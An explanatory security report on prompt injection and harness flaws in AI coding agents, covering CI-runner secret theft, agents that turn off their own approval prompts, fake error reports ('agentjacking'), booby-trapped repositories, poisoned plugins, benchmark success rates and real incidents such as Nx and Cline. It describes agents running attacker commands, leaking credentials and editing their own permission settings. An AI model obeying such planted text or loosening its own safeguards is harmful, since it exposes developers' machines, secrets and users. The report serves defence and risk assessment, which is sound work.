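Elad Meged of Novee Security presented broader findings at the Black Hat USA conference on 5 August 2026. He tested Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex on the repositories where their makers develop them. According to Arent's notes from the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Meged chose these vendors so that nobody could say the victims didn't understand agents. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the attacks worked against default configurations.

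Anyone with a GitHub account could start these attacks by opening an issue. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that opening an issue was enough to run code on the runners for Anthropic's and Google's repositories. At OpenAI, it let Meged take over the agent's next scheduled run. Witts says more generally that secrets were stolen from the vendors' repositories, but Security Arsenal's narrower account of the OpenAI result seems safer to rely on.

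SC Media reports that, in Claude Code's case, running code on the machine could expose access tokens and let an attacker change the repository. Meged found a second way to get data out, by encoding it in requests to a repository he controlled on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* identifies the problem as a leak through an allowed domain. A filter that checks only the destination would allow these requests because they go to a well-known site.

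The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum CVSS score, 10.0. According to PointGuard AI, the tool could execute code before its sandbox started.

With Codex, the attacker's instructions persisted from one run of the workflow to the next, which makes the theft harder to trace. One run can read a stranger's issue and leave instructions that a later run follows with different permissions. The later run's log may show no contact with the stranger, and checking who triggered that run wouldn't help if it was scheduled.

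Similar set-ups exist outside the vendors' own repositories. Daelman's earlier *PromptPwnd* investigation found the same general weakness at five or more Fortune 500 companies, though that figure does not measure thefts. PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its findings.

One remedy is to keep secrets away from the agent. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub keeps access tokens in a separate program that makes requests for the agent, so the agent never handles them. GitHub also removes secrets from the environment variables that the agent can see. These measures protect the credentials but not everything they give access to. The GitLost agent, for example, used the access it already had without leaking a credential.

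### Closing the exits

Each exit needs its own control, and most of the controls leave something open.

| Exit | How the data gets out | Control that closes it | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent contacts the attacker's server and includes the data in the request | Block outgoing connections except to listed sites | Misuse of a listed site |
| Rendered image | The user's screen loads images whose addresses, or their order, encode the data | Stop displaying images, as GitHub did in Copilot Chat | A link that the user clicks |
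| Public comment | The agent posts the data under an issue or pull request | Deny private access to agents that can post publicly, or have a person approve each comment | Data that the reviewer doesn't recognise as private |
| Commit | The agent saves the data in a file or in the note attached to a change, then publishes it | Keep the agent's changes in a private place until someone has reviewed and scanned them | Encoded data, and source code that doesn't look like a password |
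| Permitted site | The agent sends the data to the attacker's own page on a site that the filter allows | Limit the agent to particular accounts and repositories on that site, or block the site | Requests whose real target the filter can't see |

Leaks through a permitted site are probably the hardest to block, because the agent may need that site for its work. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes a personal project in which the blogger gave Claude a GitHub token limited to two repositories and filtered its traffic. Claude could still post issues in other public repositories, because GitHub lets any logged-in account do so.

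The filter caught this when Claude used GitHub's older programming interface, where the web address names the repository. GitHub's newer interface uses a single address for every request and names the repository in the body, and a test issue sent that way got past the filter. To block such requests, the filter would have to parse the body of each one to determine its effect. Blocking GitHub entirely would also work, but the agent could no longer read issues or submit changes there.

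## How can injected text make the tool change code or run commands?

Besides making a coding agent leak data, planted text can lead it to loosen its own permissions, start a program on the developer's machine, or weaken the software the developer is writing. Security researchers call it remote code execution when an attacker runs a program of their choice on someone else's computer, and it is usually among the worst results a flaw can have.

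### Loosening the tool's own permissions

A harness usually stores its settings for which actions need approval in ordinary files. If the agent can edit those files freely, injected text can make it turn off the approval prompts before it takes a harmful action.

GitHub Copilot had this flaw, CVE-2025-53773, which one of the people who found it explains in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. In the VS Code editor, Copilot's agent could create and change files in the project folder, including the project's editor settings, without asking. It saved its edits immediately instead of holding them for review. One experimental setting, present in every normal installation, turned off all of Copilot's approval prompts, including those for terminal commands.

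For the demonstration, the researcher put instructions in a source file and had Copilot work on that file. Copilot added the setting, which took effect immediately, and then ran a command that opened the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attack works. In another version, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the machine to a server that could control it. The flaw affected Windows, macOS and Linux, and the instructions could also have come from a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of a tool. Instructions written in invisible characters worked several times but unreliably. Models often refuse them, and VS Code usually warns the user about the characters.

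The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in August. At least two other researchers had found it independently. The severity details in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) work out to a base score of 7.8, which is high. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 13 August. The demonstration used VS Code, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft editor, as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12.

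Protecting one setting isn't enough. Embrace The Red points to other project files that Copilot could edit to the same effect, such as the list of tasks the editor can run and the definitions of MCP servers. Many developers use several agents in one project, so one agent could also rewrite another's list of permitted commands. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* collects public posts about the flaw. In one from November 2025, the writer claims to have bypassed the August fix and says Microsoft responded with a second fix, under the identifier CVE-2025-64660.

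A sandbox may not help either if the agent can write settings from inside it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments, often run outside the sandbox. An agent confined to the project folder could therefore add a command to a settings file there, and the harness could later run it with the developer's full access. NVIDIA advises companies to stop agents from writing to any configuration file, even inside the project.

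### Starting a program on the developer's machine

An attacker who can make a harmful command look like part of the job doesn't have to change the settings. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed this with agents checking code for security problems. They call the attack "Friendly Fire", according to The Hacker News (2026).

The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library that looks up geographic coordinates, and added a few files. One was a script that appeared to run several well-known code-checking tools but also started a harmful compiled program. Compiled programs are hard to read, so the researchers put source code for a harmless program with a matching name beside it. They also copied pieces of text from that source into the harmful program, so that an agent inspecting it would find signs that it had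 been built from that source. Finally, they added a short note to the README recommending the script as a security check.

Khlaaf and Milanov then asked each agent to test the library's security. They used Claude Code in auto mode, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex in auto-review, with GPT-5.5. Both modes use a classifier to approve actions. The agents read the README, opened the script, examined the compiled program and the decoy source, and judged them safe. They then ran the script without asking the user, which started the attacker's program.

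The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 identified that the program didn't match its supposed source. Both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither found any. Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack many times, but they don't give a success rate. The attack also worked through rules files, which Liu and colleagues used in their AIShellJack tests.

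The request to "perform security testing" may have made the attack easier, since a person given that request might well run the project's own security checker, and would have less reason to if asked only to read the code. Even so, vendors advertise these agents for work on unfamiliar code, and the classifiers are supposed to catch a dangerous program regardless of why the agent runs it.

In its plain-language summary of Khlaaf and Milanov's work, the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and doubts that human approval helps much when people are busy and used to clicking yes. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI partly disagrees. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, command execution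 and a sensitive environment while relying only on a classifier for protection.

The experiment better supports Mahammadli's narrower conclusion. An agent that could only read files would have been just as easy to mislead about the compiled program, but it couldn't have run the program. Khlaaf and Milanov answer that attackers can escape from sandboxes and cite two published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but they didn't attempt an escape in this experiment. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI of their attack, although it fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws.

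### A repository with the harmful command stored elsewhere

A careful reviewer could have found the extra program in the geopy copy. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Andre Hall and Miller Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, describe an attack that keeps the harmful command out of the project altogether. A developer gives Claude Code the link to an unfamiliar repository and asks it to get the project running.

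Claude Code installs the listed packages and tries to start the application. The application does not start and displays an error message with the command for first-time set-up. Many real programs do the same, so Claude Code runs the command. The command starts a script that looks up a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of website addresses, which can also store short pieces of text. The attacker controls the record, and the script runs whatever text comes back.

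In the demonstration, the text was a command that connected the developer's machine to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on that machine with the developer's permissions. He could then read access keys and install something to let him back in later. The developer saw only two lines reporting that set-up had started and finished. The attacker could replace the command at any time by editing the DNS record, without changing the project's history.

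Hall and Engelbrecht are right that no scanner or human reviewer would find the command itself, but a careful reader would be suspicious of the set-up script because it openly fetches text from the internet and runs it. An inexperienced developer following the README by hand would also have fallen for the trick. With an agent, the developer may never see the script, and the agent has less reason to examine it closely because running it fixes the error.

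### Agentjacking: a false error report

Both repository attacks require the victim to download something. In June 2026, the company Tenet Security published an attack called "agentjacking", which reaches developers through a service they already use. The attack used Sentry, which developers use to collect error reports from websites and applications.

A website that uses Sentry contains a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which lets visitors' browsers send error reports but not read them. Sentry tells customers that the key is safe to publish, but anyone who finds it can send a false report. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet formatted false reports to look like Sentry's own advice when they reached an agent through Sentry's MCP server. The reports included a command under the heading "Resolution". When a developer asked the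 agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent read the report and ran the command with the developer's privileges.

Tenet's command downloaded a test package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the package checked which sensitive settings and files were present and sent limited details to Tenet's server, labeling the traffic as a security scan. A criminal's package could have sent the credentials in those settings and files.

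News reports repeated three figures from this research, which measure different things.

Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations by searching websites and published code for usable DSNs. Only 71 of them were among the million most popular sites. Strangers can use a DSN to send error reports to the organisation, but the organisation may not have connected a coding agent to Sentry. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the victims Tenet could have reached through these DSNs than to a count of vulnerable agents.

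The second figure, more than 100, counts agents that ran the test package. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports over 100 agents, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports agents at over 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet calls the testing controlled, which seems to mean that Tenet controlled the package, since the agents belonged to real companies. This figure is the strongest of the three because the whole attack had to work in each case.

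The third figure is an 85% success rate. Muncaster reports it across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, whereas Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, reports it for Claude Code alone. Neither gives the number of attempts, and 85% of 20 attempts would be much weaker evidence than 85% of 2,000. Multiplying 85% by the 2,388 organisations to estimate the number of possible victims would be wrong, since many of those organisations may not use an agent with Sentry.

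Tenet also instructed agents to ignore untrusted data, and they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent investigating an error treats the planted fix as the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. This is an explanation rather than a test result, but it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that injected text works better when it imitates a model's own reasoning. *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a post by the code-review vendor Hyrax, says that Tenet also reached a sandboxed Codex agent on a CI runner, because the attack arrived in data the agent was supposed to read.

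Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and declined to make a fundamental fix. It added a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's reports. An attacker can get past it by changing the wording, but Sentry can reasonably argue that its service exists to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, and that a report may legitimately contain commands or code.

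Sentry suggested that model vendors deal with the problem. Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session, but notes that Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to judge every command either. He compares this with early cloud computing, before vendors and customers had agreed who was responsible for what. Other services that pass outsiders' text to agents have the same weakness. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

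### Changing the software being written

Planted text can also alter the product the developer is building, most crudely by having the tool delete parts of it. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added a hidden instruction to his own project telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but that other agents didn't. Developers would probably notice missing tests quickly and could restore them from the project's history.

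A small change is harder to notice. Suppose an online shop lets customers view their invoices, and the code checks that each invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. A stranger files a bug report saying that some customers get an error, and words it so that the agent treats the ownership check as the cause. The agent removes the check and runs the tests, which pass because they only confirm that customers can open their own invoices. The proposed change makes the code two lines shorter and fixes the reported error, but it also lets every customer read every invoice.

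An agent can also add a dependency, an outside package that the software needs to run. The edit may be a single line with a plausible name, but the package's code then runs on the machine of every developer who installs it, and often on the CI runner. The package's publisher can also release a harmful update months later. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a self-copying program that spread to about 100 internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages, which led to a second infection. Trent doesn't explain how the attacker took over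 the session, so the intrusion may not have involved prompt injection.

Build files, which set out the steps that turn source code into a finished product, including which programs to run, are a third target. If an agent adds a step that downloads something during the build, the released product can contain code that isn't in the project's source. Reviewers who concentrate on the application's main code may pay little attention to these files.

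These changes can outlast the session because they are stored in the project. The planted text leaves the agent's context when the session ends, but the code still lacks the check or includes the extra package. Colleagues receive the altered code the next time they update their copies, and customers receive it with the next release. If the project is a library, other companies build it into their products, so the altered code can reach people who have never heard of the coding tool. Deleting the original bug report doesn't fix the code. The maintainers have to find the altered lines and publish a corrected version, and their users have to install it.

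The lines are hard to find because the edited code doesn't show why the agent wrote it. Hyrax points out that a reviewer sees an ordinary proposal with a plausible description and no longer has access to the context behind it. A model with poisoned training data could make the same edit without any planted text. Hyrax recommends looking closely at any change that contacts a new internet address, reads environment variables without a clear reason, or touches files near stored credentials. These checks would help with many harmful packages but wouldn't catch the missing invoice check.

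An attacker can also make changes that persist into later sessions. Trent describes malware that adds start-up commands to Claude Code's settings, or tasks to VS Code's, so that it runs again whenever a session starts or someone opens the folder. Uninstalling the package that delivered the malware doesn't remove those entries. According to Tenet's follow-up research from August, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, an attacker can also leave a way back in through the agent's memory and tools. Embrace The Red warned that planted instructions could spread like a virus if a hijacked agent copied them into a developer's other projects and published the result.

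### Flaws that need no persuasion of the model

In all the demonstrations so far, a model read misleading text and chose a harmful action. Some attacks on coding agents bypass the model and exploit the way the harness loads a project or an extension. These attacks exploit configuration flaws, which have different remedies, though news reports often call them prompt injection too. Training a model to resist planted text doesn't help if the harness starts the attacker's program before the model has read anything.

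Many attacks exploit both the model and the harness. In the Copilot flaw, the misled model edited the settings file and the harness let the edit take effect without approval. Microsoft could fix the flaw by changing the harness. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee describes his attacks on CI runners similarly, calling prompt injection only the delivery mechanism for flaws in the harness's trust decisions.

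TrustFall, an attack that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, starts a program on the developer's machine without misleading the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and the command-line tools of Cursor and Copilot all read configuration files from the project folder. Such a file can define an MCP server, which the harness starts as an ordinary program. An attacker needs two small files, one that defines a server with a harmless name and one that approves it automatically. When a developer opens the folder and confirms that they trust it, the attacker's program starts with the developer's permissions.

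Pressing Enter means yes in all four tools, but they differ in how much they show the developer first. Gemini CLI lists the MCP servers by name, Cursor's tool mentions MCP in general terms, and Copilot's tool doesn't mention it. Claude Code asks whether the developer created or trusts the project. An earlier version of its prompt warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered to trust the folder with MCP turned off, but Anthropic removed that choice.

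Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. In its view, a developer who trusts a folder consents to everything in it, including MCP servers, so a program that starts afterwards is doing what the user allowed. *AI Coding Tools Carry Hidden Risks as Claude Flaws Exposed Developer Machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic did patch three Claude Code flaws found in 2025 by researchers at the security company Check Point, including ways to run commands from a project's settings without proper consent.

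Adversa accepts that the boundary belongs at the trust prompt, but argues that the prompt doesn't make clear what people are agreeing to. That seems right. Developers commonly download a project to find out whether it is safe, and someone who says yes so that the agent can read the files may not realise that this also starts a program. The argument that the user consented is even weaker on a CI runner, where Claude Code has no screen to show the prompt on. If a company's workflow runs Claude Code on outsiders' pull requests, a stranger can include the configuration file in one and reach the runner's credentials. Adversa published a working demonstration of this.

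Companies can block the automatic approval on every developer's machine through Claude Code's centrally managed settings, which a project's files can't override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says he has rarely seen companies do so.

Plugin4Shell, which AIR Security disclosed in September 2026, affected plugins instead of projects. A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version, identified by a hash, a string of characters that the version-control system computes from the contents. Trent explains that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could use the approved hash as the name of a branch containing different code. The tool would then install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version.

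Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin with a malicious one without the developer doing anything. Unlike prompt injection, this problem has an exact fix, because software can compute the hash of the code it received and refuse to continue if it differs from the expected hash.

AIR reported the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when AIR disclosed the flaw publicly. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and directed users to Antigravity, so anyone still using Gemini CLI remains vulnerable.

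## How often do the attacks succeed, and have they been used on real developers?

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but to judge the risk, a customer also needs to know how often attacks succeed against current tools and whether anyone has used them on real developers. Published success rates for prompt injection range from under 1% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

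### AIShellJack

In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of coding agents, using a framework they call AIShellJack. They based their attacks on Atomic Red Team, an open-source collection of commands that companies run on their own machines to check whether their security software detects intrusions. Each command corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods real intruders have used. The resulting 314 payloads (pieces of planted text) covered 70 techniques, including searching for passwords, creating user accounts and turning off security services.

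They rewrote any description that mentioned stealing or adversaries and put each payload in a rules file, under a heading that made it a required first step. Most payloads described the action in ordinary words, so the model had to work out the command itself.

For each test, the framework opened a public project containing the altered rules file, asked the editor to refactor (reorganise) the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the editor ran over the next three minutes. Liu and colleagues let both editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code, run commands without approval. They tried Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model automatically, on five projects. They also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in each editor on one of these, a TypeScript project. In total, they ran 2,826 tests, once each.

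In Auto mode, Cursor ran the attacker's command in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project, the rate with Claude was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini, it was 41.1% in Copilot, the lowest rate in the study. The paper gives both 76.8% and 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor, but 73.9% is probably right because it adds up to about 100% with the failures listed beside it. Both models were much easier to attack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the tool around the model seems to matter a good deal.

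A program judged each attack by comparing the commands the editor ran with the expected command. It counted a success if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if any matching part went beyond routine set-up such as changing folders. This is a loose standard, so two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand. The program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, but only 89.6% of the successes carried out the whole harmful action. The reported success rates therefore include some attacks that were only partly completed.

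They also mix mild actions with severe ones. Payloads for "discovery", which means gathering information about the machine, succeeded 91.1% of the time in Cursor's Auto mode, and one of them only listed the environment variables. The exfiltration payloads, of which there were only nine, succeeded 55.6% of the time.

The wording of the attack mattered far more than the wording of the developer's request. Liu and colleagues reran 20 payloads with five different requests, and between 15 and 19 succeeded each time. When they removed the heading that made the step compulsory, the number fell to zero or one. The 84% therefore partly reflects how well they wrote their template, and a careless attacker might almost never succeed. A persistent attacker might do better than Liu and colleagues, who didn't adjust their plain wording after failures.

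Requiring approval for commands would have stopped many of these attacks, but perhaps not all. In another 314 tests, the planted instructions were to put the harmful command in the project's source code, and the agent wrote code containing the harmful pattern in 277 of them (88.2%). A developer who later ran the program would run the command too, without seeing an approval prompt for it.

Newer models have since replaced all those in the study. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) repeated the 2025 figures in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* but ran no new tests. The 84% figure therefore describes software from the spring of 2025 and does not show how often current agents fail. The article adds a list of published flaws and a survey of malicious extensions, discussed below.

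### Scores for newer models

AI developers now publish some prompt injection test results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. The most detailed recent figures for coding come from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic tested the model with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks by trial and error, and it had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

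With no safeguards outside the model, 0.56% of the injection attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned before acting, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic also tested the model with probes that inspect tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the success rate fell to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attempt fell to 4. The previous model, Opus 4.8, did much worse on the same test without probes. 7.03% of attempts against it succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios.

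An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence it faces. Shade was only partly adaptive here. It had trained on these same 40 scenarios, an advantage few real attackers have, but it had done so against earlier models and then transferred its attacks to Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

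The card also compares models from different companies on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools. Its 1,130 attacks come from a public competition and were chosen because they worked on several models. They don't change in response to the model being tested. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

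Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. This difference would tend to favour the competitors, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and Sol is a generation older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Gray Swan also publishes its own results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It says that it pays for these public assessments and controls the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises a model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3%, with the Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, had the worst, at 94.3%. The article's 0.8% figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra measures reward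 hacking rather than prompt injection. In reward hacking, a model exploits gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Adaptive? | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor and Copilot with 2025 models, AIShellJack | 1 per payload | No | Command approval switched off | 41.1–84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Shade coding test | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly | None outside the model | 7.03% of attempts, 23 scenarios |
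| Claude Opus 5, same test | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly | None outside the model | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, same test | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly | Probes | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, fixed attacks | None outside the model | 2.0% chance of a success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | No, fixed attacks | Any that OpenAI's public service includes | 20.0% chance of a success |
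| Gemini 4 Argon, Frontier Hazard Tracker | 15 | Not reported by UA.News | Not reported by UA.News | 2.3% chance of a success |

Anthropic's later models seem to have kept these gains. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant than Opus 5. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those requests come from the user, so a model can become more resistant to injection while also becoming more willing to help a malicious user.

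Cheaper models have improved too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding tests. Haiku was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen. Most of these tests left out the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

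The model that a customer selects may not be the one that answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that a classifier can send some requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests, and Fable 5.1 still had the best result of any Claude model up to then on the Gray Swan benchmark. The arrangement can change with each of Anthropic's frequent releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes the next pair of models, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards.

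These scores are hard to compare across tests, because a score of 0% means only that one particular attacker failed. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without any safeguards. In July, the newer Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time, or 17.44% when it didn't reason first. The newer model may have been weaker, but it seems more likely that the test was stronger.

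AIShellJack's 84% and Opus 5's 0.56% also come from different kinds of attack, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much safer agents have become. AIShellJack put its attack text in rules files, which agents are supposed to obey, while Anthropic defines injection as an instruction hidden in tool results. The best evidence of progress is the drop from 7.03% to 0.56% between two models on the same test.

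An agent that resists attacks well in coding can be much more vulnerable in other tasks. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the Shade coding test but 29.7% in Anthropic's test of browser use. Both figures are relevant to a developer whose coding agent also operates a browser.

Attacks designed for a specific task can also succeed against a model that scores well in testing. Only 0.31% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded in the Shade coding test, yet it ran the harmful program in Khlaaf and Milanov's geopy experiment. That attack relied on convincing the agent that a program was safe, and judging a program's safety may require a different kind of judgement from spotting a stray instruction. Tenet's 85% success rate for agentjacking also came from an attack built around one service.

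### Why a single rate misleads

Attackers can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a tool resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker who files 100 malicious bug reports succeeds at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

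The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against an older model worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The Opus 5 coding test shows a similar gap. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had an independent 0.56% chance of success, Shade would be expected to succeed at least once in about 67% of the 40 scenarios, or 27. Its successes were instead concentrated in 13 scenarios, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the others.

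This happens whenever some targets are easier than others. As an extreme case, imagine 100 projects, one of which falls to every attack while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each project the attacker has still broken into only one. In general, if $p_i$ is the success rate against target $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ targets, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

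The formula with the average rate therefore gives an upper limit when the only complication is that targets differ. But a customer doesn't know in advance whether her project is one of the easier targets, and if it is, her risk is higher than the average.

An attacker who learns from failure can exceed the limit. Levi kept rewording his request to GitHub's agent until it worked, so his later attempts had better odds than his first. But a maintainer may notice a run of strange bug reports and block the account. Anthropic notes that its own test left out this risk and allowed the attacker many attempts.

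An attacker can also reach many developers with one planted text, for example by putting it in a popular library. If each of 100 developers' agents has a 1% chance of obeying the text, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. But developers who use the same agent on the same file will tend to get similar results, so most planted texts might catch nobody while an occasional one catches dozens. For a library with 10,000 users, even a 0.1% success rate would mean ten victims on average.

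### Incidents outside the laboratory

Several attacks on real products have involved coding agents. In some, the attacker had already broken in by other means and did not need to manipulate a model.

The first widely reported case, in July 2025, involved Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. An intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the public repository for the assistant's VS Code extension. The code, which Amazon then published in version 1.84.0, contained a prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. Amazon released a clean version and said that a syntax error had prevented the code from running and that the attack had affected no customer resources.

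According to Amazon, no model carried out the prompt's instructions. The intruder had altered the product itself rather than hiding the prompt in content the assistant might read, so this was a software supply-chain attack that was meant to do its damage through a prompt. A model that resisted every injection in a README could still have received this prompt as if the user had typed it.

In August 2025, attackers published harmful versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. They had stolen a publishing token by exploiting a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows. The flaw was an ordinary shell injection, in which a program runs part of a pull request's title as a command, and it didn't involve an AI model. The harmful versions were available for about five hours. When installed, they collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets and uploaded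 them to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

The harmful code also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the victim's machine. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks turned off and prompted it to search for sensitive files. Security companies examining the results reported that some agents complied and others refused. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted more than 2,000 distinct secrets in the uploads, and the attackers later used stolen tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

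Some of the agents in the Nx case followed the attacker's prompt, but the attacker's program was already running with the developer's permissions. It could have searched the disk without the agents, and it collected many of the secrets itself. The agents didn't give the attacker access, though they may have made the search more thorough.

The Cline case of February 2026 is closer to the attacks that researchers had warned about. The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used Claude in a GitHub workflow to sort incoming bug reports. On 9 February, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to take over that workflow through the title of a bug report and then reach the credentials for publishing Cline. The maintainers removed the workflow, but one of the publishing tokens remained valid. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool,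 which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine.

The altered version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline said the rest of the package was unchanged, so the confirmed harm was an unwanted program with broad access to the machine, with no confirmed theft. Khan wrote that someone else had found his test of the technique and used it against Cline. If he is right, a model followed planted instructions, and this led to the release of altered software to thousands of machines. That explanation fits the timing and the stolen token, but it rests largely on Khan's account.

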